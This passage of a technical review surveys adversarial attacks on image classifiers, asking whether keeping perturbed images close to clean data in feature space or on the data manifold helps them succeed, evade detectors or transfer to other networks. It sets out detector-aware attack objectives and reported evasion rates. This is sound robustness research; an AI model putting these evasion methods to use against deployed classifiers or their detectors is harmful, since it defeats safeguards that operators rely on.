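For example, with $g_c = (3, 1)$ and $g_d = (-3, 1)$, the result is $(0.6, 1.8)$. This vector is at right angles to $g_d$, so a small step along it leaves the detector's loss almost unchanged but still advances the attack on the classifier.

The team tested these methods on four detectors, including the one by Sperl and colleagues. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that reached the chosen label undetected, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images. The budgets are per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each entry is for the better of the two versions.

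| Detector | Attack success in the inventors' tests | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors planted in the network | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sperl and colleagues | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Comparison with a second, transformed network | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At the larger budget, Bryniarski and colleagues cut the classifiers' accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%. For the pixel-statistics detector, they replaced the original final stage with a small neural network. Only the first two detectors use the network's internal activations, so the results aren't all about feature space. They still suggest that when adding a distance penalty lowers an attack's success, the cause may be a poor search rather than a real conflict between closeness and success.

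Carlini and Wagner had run into a similar problem with another of Feinman and colleagues' detectors, which randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the prediction varies. The detector still caught 60% of the examples made with their first combined objective. The detector's term in that objective varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to handle well, so they replaced it with the classifier's loss summed over many randomised copies of the network. The attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

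### Increasing the penalty step by step

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) varied the weight of a distance penalty while keeping the size of the perturbation fixed, which makes it the closest study here to a dose-response experiment. Its attack tries to change a picture so much that people can no longer recognise it while the network keeps the original label, unlike an ordinary attack, which uses a small change to get a new label. The rules therefore set a minimum change but no maximum. In a small pilot, five volunteers recognised only 9% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean change of about 12, while the network still labelled every image correctly.

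Without a penalty, a Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-18's penultimate layer flagged all of these images. Borji then minimised

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $y$ is the original label and $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance. In the table, success means that the network kept the original label, and the detector's threshold allows 5% false positives. The vision transformer is a different kind of network that splits an image into patches and compares them with one another.

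| Penalty $\lambda$ | ResNet-18: success | ResNet-18: detection | Vision transformer: success | Vision transformer: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | – | – |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

A penalty of 0.001 was enough to reduce detection on the ResNet-18 from 100% to 0% without lowering attack success. The Euclidean size of the change to the image stayed between 12.02 and 12.07 throughout, so the attack didn't escape detection by changing the image less.

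Borji also fitted a second detector on separate data that the attacker hadn't used. On the ResNet-18, it had the same detection rates as the first detector at every penalty. On the vision transformer, it flagged 42% of images without the penalty and 1% with a penalty of 0.001. The attacker therefore didn't need the detector's exact parameters, although both detectors used the features of the network under attack.

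The results for success are harder to interpret. Success was already 100% without the penalty, so the experiment couldn't have shown that closeness raises it. Larger penalties lowered success, and the drop began at smaller penalties on the vision transformer, where success was down to 66% at 0.02. Borji attributes this to a strong pull in feature space overwhelming the requirement of a large change. But the objective is a simple weighted sum of the kind that Bryniarski and colleagues criticise, so a better search might have kept success high at larger penalties.

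Detection also depended on the distance measure and the layer. A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine distance flagged none of the images even without a penalty. The images were already close to clean data by that measure, although they were far from it by Mahalanobis distance. With a penalty of 0.01 on the penultimate layer alone, a Mahalanobis detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images, down from 100%. When the penalty covered both layers, that fell to 0%, and every attack still succeeded.

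Another detector, which fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class, also had a detection rate of 0% with a properly calibrated threshold. It had initially flagged every adversarial image at every penalty, but Borji had set its threshold on the same data used to fit it, and its false-positive rate on new clean images was 77%.

### Does this apply to ordinary attacks?

In Borji's experiment, the pull towards clean data can help the attacker, whose goal is to keep the image's original label. An image whose features stay near clean data of its original class will probably keep that label. An ordinary attacker wants to change the label, so the same pull is an obstacle, while a pull towards clean data of the wrong class helps. An ordinary attacker can also change the pixels only up to a set limit, whereas Borji's attack has no such limit.

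Borji used only images that the network had classified correctly, so every failed attack changed the label. At a penalty of 1, this happened to 89% of the images on the ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis detector flagged none of them, and a low-confidence monitor flagged only 1%. An attacker who wanted a wrong label and didn't mind ruining the picture would count these as successes. As the penalty grew, the success rate fell by Borji's definition but rose by the usual one, which counts a changed label as a success.

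The 11% that kept their label is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. A strong penalty seems to have pulled the features towards whichever class was easiest to reach, regardless of the label. If so, rewarding closeness to clean data of *any* class has no consistent effect on attack success.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides more direct evidence on ordinary attacks. As a baseline for their own detector, they attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector that treats each feature as independent. The attacks were targeted, could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and were designed to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score together. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught none of the successful examples on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 0.2% on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes).

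On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was about 0.006, so it nearly always scored a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one. By this measure, the adversarial examples were closer to clean data than clean images were. Across all the configurations Vashagh and Razavi-Far evaluated, between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the targeted attacks succeeded. An ordinary attack can therefore defeat a distance detector within a normal budget and still reach the wrong label almost every time. However, success was again so high that closeness could hardly have increased it.

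### Detectors trained for aware attackers

Defenders have responded by training detectors on the attacks that evade them. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and repeatedly retrained the detector on examples built to fool both. They generated these examples with the selective and orthogonal methods of Bryniarski and colleagues, assuming an attacker with full access to both models, and reported much better detection of such attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

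In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed a related defence. They copy the classifier and train the copy, called the verifier, to recover the true label of adversarial examples. The training examples fool the original classifier, are designed to confuse the verifier, and have internal activations that resemble those of the target class. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. In their tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, including both networks and the rejection rule.

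The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate when the attack targeted that detector. The Euclidean attack is in the style of Carlini and Wagner, with a budget of 3.

| Dataset | Verifier, PGD at 8/255 per pixel | Verifier, Euclidean attack | Mahalanobis baseline, PGD at 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 3% | 0% |
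| SVHN | 42% | 2% | 1.4% |
| STL-10 | 47% | 62% | 0.2% |

The verifier did much better than the baseline against PGD, but it still missed more than half of the examples. Its detection rates were almost the same for two other per-pixel attacks that it hadn't seen in training. It caught almost nothing from the Euclidean attack on two of the three datasets, probably because all its training examples had a per-pixel budget.

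Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested whether the reward for resembling the target class made their training examples more useful. The reward improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made it slightly worse at detection. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against aware PGD was 0.79 with the reward and 0.83 without it. Training against aware attacks mattered far more, since in a separate comparison the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 without it.

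Kaul and colleagues, whose detector compares an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after secret rounding of the pixels, published their tests in October 2026. Their attacker knew the classifier, the feature extractor and the rounding method, but not the secret key. To make up for this, the attacker averaged the penalty over many guesses at the key. Detection stayed between 84% and 90% on three datasets, compared with about 98% for ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. (These figures probably give the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector sorts correctly.)

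These rates are much higher than the verifier's, but the attacker was weaker in two ways. It lacked the key, and its choice of distance worked directly against changing the label. Both of the aware attacks that Kaul and colleagues tried rewarded the altered image for keeping the features of its own original, in feature space and after rounding. Neither tried copying a clean image of another class, which is how Tramèr and colleagues had succeeded. Running such an attack with and without the key would show how much of the protection comes from the geometry and how much from secrecy.

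## Attacks confined to the data manifold

The attacks in the previous section stayed close to clean data in feature space. Other researchers have instead confined attacks in pixel space, so that each altered image still looks like something a camera or a pen could have produced. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and researchers usually assume that natural images fill only a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the data manifold. If closeness to clean data made attacks more successful, attacks that stay on the manifold should succeed more often than attacks that are free to leave it.

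Being on the manifold is a stricter condition than having ordinary features. An image exactly on the manifold is a possible natural image, so its features in every layer are ones a natural image can have. An image with ordinary features can still be off the manifold. The feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues had nearly the same features as clean photographs, but their pixels carried a faint added pattern that natural photographs presumably lack.

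### Substitutes for an unknown manifold

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs, so each experiment needs a substitute.

One way to keep an attack on the data manifold is to use artificial data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset called FONTS by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. A known set of numbers produces each image, so an attacker who changes those numbers instead of the pixels can't leave the manifold.

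For real images, a generative model can play the same role. An encoder compresses an image into a short code $z$, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The attacker looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the code:

$$\max_{\zeta} L(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so that an altered 5 should still be a 5. The altered images are only as natural as the decoder's output, and some of the letters were malformed.

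The crudest substitute for the manifold is a flat patch around the image. The patch's directions can be the leading eigenvectors of the training data's covariance matrix, which PCA keeps because images vary most along them. They can also come from an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together). The researcher nudges each number in the image's code, decodes the result and uses the resulting changes in the image as the directions that span the patch.

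### Nearly at right angles

Stutz and colleagues ran PGD on ordinary networks and found that the perturbations were almost at right angles to the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the size of the perturbation. They found the same on a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with a flat patch through 50 nearest neighbours.

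A perturbation in a random direction would also have over 99% of its length off the manifold, because the FONTS images have 784 pixels and the measurement allowed only about six dimensions of variation along the manifold. With 50 neighbours, the figure for a random direction is about 97%. The result therefore shows that PGD doesn't favour directions along the manifold, but not that it favours directions away from it.

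Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared attacks with random directions. They believe that training first pulls the decision boundary very close to the manifold, then bends it slightly so that each training image is on the correct side. An attacker then needs only a short step straight off the manifold to cross the boundary. They observed this in toy examples with two or three dimensions.

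An experiment on real images used an autoencoder's flat patch to compare three versions of PGD: one unconstrained, one confined to the patch (on-manifold), and one confined to directions perpendicular to it (off-manifold). All three stopped as soon as the label changed. Off-manifold examples lay 1 to 3% farther from the original image than unconstrained ones, while on-manifold examples lay several times as far away.

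| Dataset | Pixel dimensions | Patch dimensions | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, PGD | On-manifold distance, relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The length ratio is the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random direction, it is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the pixel space and $k$ is the dimension of the patch.

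A little algebra explains why the last two columns agree so well. Suppose that the network is roughly linear near the image and that a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the margin $m$ by $g^\top\delta$. The shortest perturbation that flips the label points along $g$ and has length $m/\|g\|$. If the attacker may only move within the patch, the shortest one has length $m/\|Pg\|$, where $Pg$ is the part of $g$ inside the patch. The on-manifold attack therefore has to go farther by a factor of

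$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|Pg\|},$$

which is the length ratio of the unconstrained perturbation. So the large distances on the manifold mostly reflect how few directions the attacker has left. Confinement to a *random* patch of the same size would have cost the attacker more on MNIST and ImageNet, and somewhat less on CIFAR-10. Only CIFAR-10 shows the preference for leaving the manifold that the dimpled model predicts. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it.

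They also kept only the on-manifold part of each unconstrained perturbation, which preserved 8% of the attack's effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The linear approximation predicts about 7%, 3% and 3%, so the geometry roughly accounts for this result too. The result is also consistent with *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that building a pretrained autoencoder into adversarial training weakens attacks by pulling adversarial examples towards the manifold of normal ones.

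In these experiments, "on-manifold" refers to the direction of a perturbation, not to where the resulting example lies. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image was on average 7.88 away from the image, while the unconstrained adversarial examples were only about 0.3 away. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also trained on just two classes each. Still, the directions seem meaningful. When PGD changed an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part of the perturbation darkened the strokes that close the 8's loops, while the rest looked like noise.

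### Curves that cross themselves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided the problem of approximation with a dataset called Squiggles. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program can work out the correct answer for any curve, including one that an attacker has altered. A standard network trained on 66 million curves reached 98.75% accuracy.

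They then attacked the numbers that generate each curve, using nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. Accuracy was still 94.8% at the most effective budget. PGD on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86% with a Euclidean budget so small that the change is very hard to see.

There is no natural way to convert a budget for changing a curve's parameters into a budget for changing pixels, which would normally make this comparison unfair. Testing nine parameter budgets largely solves the problem, because none made the attack nearly as successful as the pixel attack. Increasing the budget helped the attacker only up to a point. Larger budgets more often changed the correct answer, and some of the altered curves became easier to classify.

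The remaining on-manifold errors tended to involve difficult curves close to the true boundary between the two classes. Stutz and colleagues had similarly found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as they gave the network more training images and its test error fell, but the success of unconstrained attacks barely depended on test error. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for.

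Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with random pixel noise, which they think of as inflating the manifold so that small perturbations stay on it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they attribute 92% of the attack's successes to perturbations leaving the manifold. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since training on noise also changes the network and may make it less sensitive to small changes of any kind. The latent attack is better evidence because it did not change the network.

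They also split the pixel attack into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and report that, for the noise-trained network, most of the attack's power came from the off-manifold part, but they give no percentage. The number of available directions may explain much of this result, as with the autoencoder patches.

The gap widened when the width and height of the images doubled. Accuracy under the best on-manifold attack was 98.62%, while the standard network became more vulnerable to pixel changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that pixel attacks need smaller changes at higher resolution. More pixels give an attacker more off-manifold directions without adding ways for the curves to vary.

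### Errors on the manifold itself

Attacks can stay on the data manifold, as the two concentric spheres mentioned earlier show. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), a retitled version of *Adversarial Spheres*, used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Its attack runs PGD but rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true class.

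One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. This is very close for the sphere, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors must be close unless they are extraordinarily rare. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can't exceed roughly

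$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In 500 dimensions, the distance limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles it. Three quite different networks came close to this limit.

Staying on the manifold restricts an attacker much less for the spheres than for images. The surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 dimensions, so the attacker gives up only one direction. The formula $\sqrt{n/k}$ gives a penalty of about 0.1%, compared with a factor of five to seven for the autoencoder patches. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the on-manifold attack found no errors.

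*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimensionality of natural images at about 10 or 24, depending on the estimator. It also estimates the dimensionality of a network's "perceptual manifold", the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, but even the most robust had a dimensionality of about 250 or 150 by the same two estimators. If these estimates are right, networks confidently label a vast range of inputs that resemble no natural image, which leaves many such inputs for an ordinary attack to find.

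Dimension probably doesn't fully explain on-manifold errors. They were scarce on Squiggles even though the program that draws the images uses 1,200 numbers per curve, but many of those numbers may have little effect on the picture. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that their theorem explains real images. On MNIST, they described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away.

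### The case for on-manifold attacks

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues from two experiments of very different quality that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

The better test uses eigenvectors as a rough approximation of the manifold. For each class in CIFAR-10, it confines a Euclidean PGD attack either to the 500 directions in which clean images vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. On a normally trained network, accuracy fell to 12% with the top 500 directions and to 22% with the bottom 500. Both attacks had the same pixel budget and the same number of directions, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that directions along this approximate manifold are more useful to an attacker.

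PGD in all 3,072 directions left only 5.27% accuracy, an attack success rate of about 94%. The rate was about 87% when the attack was confined to the top directions and 76% when it was confined to the bottom ones. An attacker who stays near the manifold does better than one confined to an equally small space away from it, but worse than an unconstrained one.

The corresponding results for an adversarially trained network are inconsistent and don't support either side until the discrepancies are resolved. According to the heading, on-manifold attacks are again stronger, but the accuracies in the text are 58.74% for the bottom 1,000 eigenvectors and 66.43% for the top 1,000, which would make off-manifold attacks stronger. The two labels may have been switched. Both figures are also below the 73.22% that the same network reportedly keeps under unconstrained PGD. At equal budgets this shouldn't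 happen, since an unconstrained attacker can make every move that a confined one can.

In their other experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran PGD on the codes of a generative model. The table shows the accuracy after each attack.

| Dataset | Normal training: pixel PGD | Normal training: latent PGD | Adversarial training: pixel PGD | Adversarial training: latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
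| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.31% | 0.34% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

On normally trained networks, the latent attack did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), worse on MNIST and about equally well on ImageNet, so its advantage was less general than the paper's summary suggests.

The results on adversarially trained networks may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the two attacks have different limits. On CIFAR-10, pixel PGD can change each pixel by at most 8/255, while latent PGD can change each number in the latent code by at most 0.1, with no limit on how far the pixels move. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images may not be close to the originals. The networks were trained against small pixel changes, so they may have failed only because latent PGD's changes were larger.

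On CIFAR-10, the generative model also blurred the images whose codes the researchers perturbed. The results table has no entry for images that were encoded and decoded without perturbation, so some of the errors may come from blur. A proper control would add noise of the same size, measured in pixel space, but in off-manifold directions.

Their theory has a similar gap between loss and errors. They model each class as a Gaussian and show that an attacker raises the loss most by moving inputs in directions where clean data hardly vary. Adversarial training then concentrates on those directions and neglects the on-manifold ones, which would explain why it gives so little protection against latent attacks. But the loss in these theorems measures how improbable an input is under the model, and an input can become very improbable without being misclassified.

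### What each comparison holds fixed

Most of the disagreement comes from the different limits that researchers place on the attacker.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues | A changed label; they compare the pixel distance needed | On-manifold attacks have to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far |
| Kindermans and Staats | A barely visible pixel budget, against the best of nine latent budgets | On-manifold attacks rarely succeed |
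| Gilmer and colleagues | The true class and the distance from the centre | Errors are close by on the manifold |
| Xiao and colleagues, eigenvectors | Pixel budget and number of directions | On-manifold directions are better on a normal network |
| Xiao and colleagues, latent codes | Separate latent and pixel budgets | Mixed on normal networks; on-manifold is stronger after adversarial training |

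Like any limit on distance, confining a perfectly optimised attack to the manifold can't make it more successful at a fixed pixel budget. How much the limit reduces the attack's success depends on how many directions remain and how useful they are. On-manifold directions may well be more useful than average, as the eigenvector experiment suggests, but there are too few of them to make up for the directions lost. If the attacker only has to keep the image plausible, much larger pixel changes become possible and on-manifold attacks can be very effective, particularly against defences designed for small changes.

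The shortage of directions on the manifold also limits attackers. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) deals with black-box attacks that see only the predicted label, and treats a search confined to a generative model's $k$-dimensional manifold as too restrictive. It instead adds the difference between two generated images to the original, which gives the search up to $2k$ dimensions and saves queries. The altered image no longer has to lie on the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues for keeping to the manifold when attacking unknown models, because off-manifold changes may fail to transfer.

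### Natural inputs and detectors

A detector that measures distance to the manifold can't flag an example that lies exactly on it. On the spheres, nothing separates an attack from one of the network's ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues argue more broadly that no identifying mark could reveal that someone has tampered with a point, but errors as a group are easy to tell from other clean points. The misclassified region contains every successful adversarial example and less than one in ten million clean points, so the total variation distance between clean and adversarial data is almost 1. A detector could measure the point's distance from the centre and compare it with the predicted label. Photographs have no equally simple measurement to check the label against, so the detector would need to be a better classifier than the one it protects.

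*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tests whether an attacker can move onto the manifold and still do damage. The targets are world models, which predict future video frames so that a robot can choose its next action. The attack corrupts the predicted frames, and a detector uses the model's own denoiser (the part that turns noise into frames) to check whether the prediction looks normal. The detector's AUROC was 0.89 at the smallest perturbation budget and 1.00 at the two larger ones.

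A detector-aware attacker then added the detector's score to the objective. With a large enough weight on that score, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the attack escaped detection, but according to the paper, this was because it no longer corrupted the frames. This is the best recent evidence that staying on a manifold can make an attack ineffective, but it has two weaknesses. First, the attacker minimised a weighted sum, the method that Bryniarski and colleagues found can miss good solutions. Second, the manifold here consists of the frames the model treats as normal, so corrupting the prediction and leaving the manifold are partly the same thing by definition. An image classifier has no such link, since it can label a natural picture of a cat "dog".

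## Does closeness help an attack transfer to other models?

Attackers with full access to a network nearly always succeed, so any effect of closeness to clean data on attack success should be easier to see in transfer, where success rates vary far more. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) compared targeted attacks built on a VGG-19 network. PGD fooled VGG-19 96% of the time, but it got a Wide ResNet to give the chosen label only 0.25% of the time. Their own attack, which is designed to make images resemble clean data of the target class, reached 32.6% on the Wide ResNet.

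### Why one network's typical dog might fool another

An ordinary attack can cross the decision boundary of the substitute model, or surrogate, at any point, and another network's boundary may be elsewhere. But good classifiers all label clean images of dogs as dogs. If networks learn similar features, other networks should also classify an adversarial example as a dog when its features in the surrogate are typical of dogs.

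There is a gap in this argument. Let $f$ be the surrogate's features and $g$ the other network's, and suppose that some function $h$ translates between them, so that $g(x) = h(f(x))$ for every clean image. If an adversarial example $x'$ has the same surrogate features as a clean dog $x_t$, the argument needs

$$g(x') = h(f(x')) = h(f(x_t)) = g(x_t).$$

The first equality may fail, because the translation only has to work for clean images and $x'$ isn't one. For it to hold, the two networks must also respond to the perturbation in similar ways. Sabour and colleagues built feature adversaries that copied a clean image's features even in a network with random weights, so a match in one network can be easy to achieve.

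### Feature-distribution attacks

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, built an early attack on this reasoning. They picked a layer of the surrogate and trained a small auxiliary network to estimate the probability that an image's features at that layer came from a given class. The attacker then changes the image to raise that probability for the target class. One variant also lowers the probability of the source class, and another adds a reward for moving away from the original's features:

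$$\max_{x'}\; q(x') + \eta\, r(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $q$ is the auxiliary network's probability for the target class. The reward $r$ is the distance between the altered and original features, divided by the length of the original feature vector, and $\eta$ is its weight. The table shows how often the second network gave the chosen label, one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, when each pixel could change by at most 16/255.

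| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Resemble the target class | 15.5% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Also leave the source class | 21.7% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| Resemble the target class and leave the original | 29.0% | 30.9% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

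Aiming for the target class's features raised transfer by a factor of four to eleven over the momentum attack. Rewarding distance from the original then raised it by another 70% or more. So the attacks that transferred best were optimized for closeness to the target class by one measure and distance from the original by another. The weight $\eta$ on the distance reward was only one millionth, so the reward probably matters mostly once the auxiliary network gives the target class a probability near one and the gradient of the target-class term has nearly vanished.

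These results are weaker evidence that closeness helps transfer than they look, because Inkawhich and colleagues raised a classifier's confidence, which isn't the same as reducing a distance, as the point at (12, 0) in the toy example shows. Transfer also depended heavily on the choice of layer and peaked in the middle of the network. The researchers suspect that later layers process the features in ways specific to one model. A follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020), uses several layers at once and also covers attackers who don't know what data the other model was trained on.

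Naseer and colleagues' attack is closer to real distribution matching. They trained a generator to perturb any image so that a fixed network's outputs for the perturbed images resemble its outputs for clean images of the target class. The main loss turns each output vector into probabilities and adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) in both directions. Another term matches the similarities among the perturbed images to those among the target-class images.

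The fairest baseline is an older attack with the same generator architecture but a loss based on the class boundary. It reached 8.4% on the Wide ResNet, compared with 32.6% for the new attack. This is good evidence for the new training method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the matching loss, because the new method also trains on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. When the fixed network is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" are its 1,000 class scores. The generator then learns to reproduce the whole pattern of scores that clean images receive, much as Tramèr and colleagues did to get past the noise test.

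### Towards clean data or away from it

Zhu and colleagues designed an untargeted attack to place examples far from clean images, and a targeted version that moves them towards clean data. Both use the same fine-tuned surrogate, so comparing them comes close to testing whether the direction affects transfer.

Bayes' rule explains what the fine-tuning does. For a perfect classifier,

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

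The left side is the direction that makes label $y$ more likely. The first term on the right points towards images typical of class $y$, and the second subtracts the direction that makes an image more typical of clean data in general. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate so that its gradient matches the first term alone. A targeted attack then moves towards typical images of the target class, while an untargeted attack moves away from typical images of the true class. Leaving out the second term also helps explain why fine-tuning makes the surrogate a less accurate classifier.

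The table shows success rates for attacks built on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The comparison on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, used 500 images.

| Model under attack | Untargeted PGD | Untargeted PGD, fine-tuned surrogate | Targeted PGD | Targeted PGD, fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 53.0% | 98.3% | 1.4% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 94.2% |
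| Inception-v3 | 20.9% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 75.9% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 50.6% | 86.6% | 8.2% | 48.6% |

The targeted attack also beat Naseer and colleagues' generator, which reached 81.1% on VGG-19 and 46.5% on Inception-v3 in the same tests. Targeted attacks therefore transferred very well when they moved examples towards clean data of the target class. But transfer doesn't require closeness to clean data in general, because untargeted attacks that moved examples away from clean data also transferred very well.

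It's not clear that either direction is the cause. The fine-tuning loss works out to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the surrogate's probability and the trace measures curvature. The first term penalises steep gradients, so it makes the surrogate smoother, and a smoother surrogate might give more transferable attacks whatever it has learned about the data. Zhu and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of the same image were almost uncorrelated between ordinary surrogates and clearly correlated between fine-tuned ones. Either explanation predicts that. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty alone would help to separate them.

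### Attacks through image generators

More recent attacks try to stay near natural images by using a generative model. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode an image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then adjust the encoding until the decoded image fools a surrogate model. They average the attack over random resizing and cropping, smooth the change to the encoding every ten steps, and penalise pixel changes above 16/255.

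Eight people also judged whether single images were original or modified. The table combines their answers with the attacks' transfer from a ResNet-50 to eight other networks, calculated from the separate success rates. P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly, while DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

| Images | Average transfer | Judged original |
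|---|---|---|
| Latent Transfer Attack | 88.7% | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 81.3% | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 46.2% | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Clean images | – | 91.5% |

The new attack transferred almost twice as well as DiffAttack, but people spotted it far more often. GI-FGSM was as easy to spot as the new attack but transferred about as badly as DiffAttack, so attacks that are easier to spot don't always transfer better. With eight participants, small differences in the last column mean little, and the answers don't show how well an automatic detector would do.

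Shaar and colleagues also switched parts of their method on and off and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the resulting images. FID fits a normal distribution to the features that a standard network computes for each of two sets of images, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. It measures closeness to clean data in feature space, but for whole sets of images and in a different network from the one under attack. The success rates here include attacks on the surrogate itself.

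| Version | FID (lower is closer) | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 34.6 | 10.2% |
| Attack on the code, with smoothing | 85.0 | 82.0% |
| Full method | 96.9 | 89.9% |
| Attack on the code alone | 122.1 | 96.8% |
| Attack on the code, with random resizing and cropping | 129.9 | 98.1% |

The closer the images were to clean data, the less often the attack succeeded. Ranking all nine versions in the experiment by FID gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, except for two versions whose success rates differ by 0.1 points. This is some of the clearest evidence on transfer, and it counts against the claim that closeness and success go together. The simplest explanation is that the less successful versions changed the images less. The experiment didn't hold the size of the change fixed, so it doesn't show how closeness affects success at a given size.

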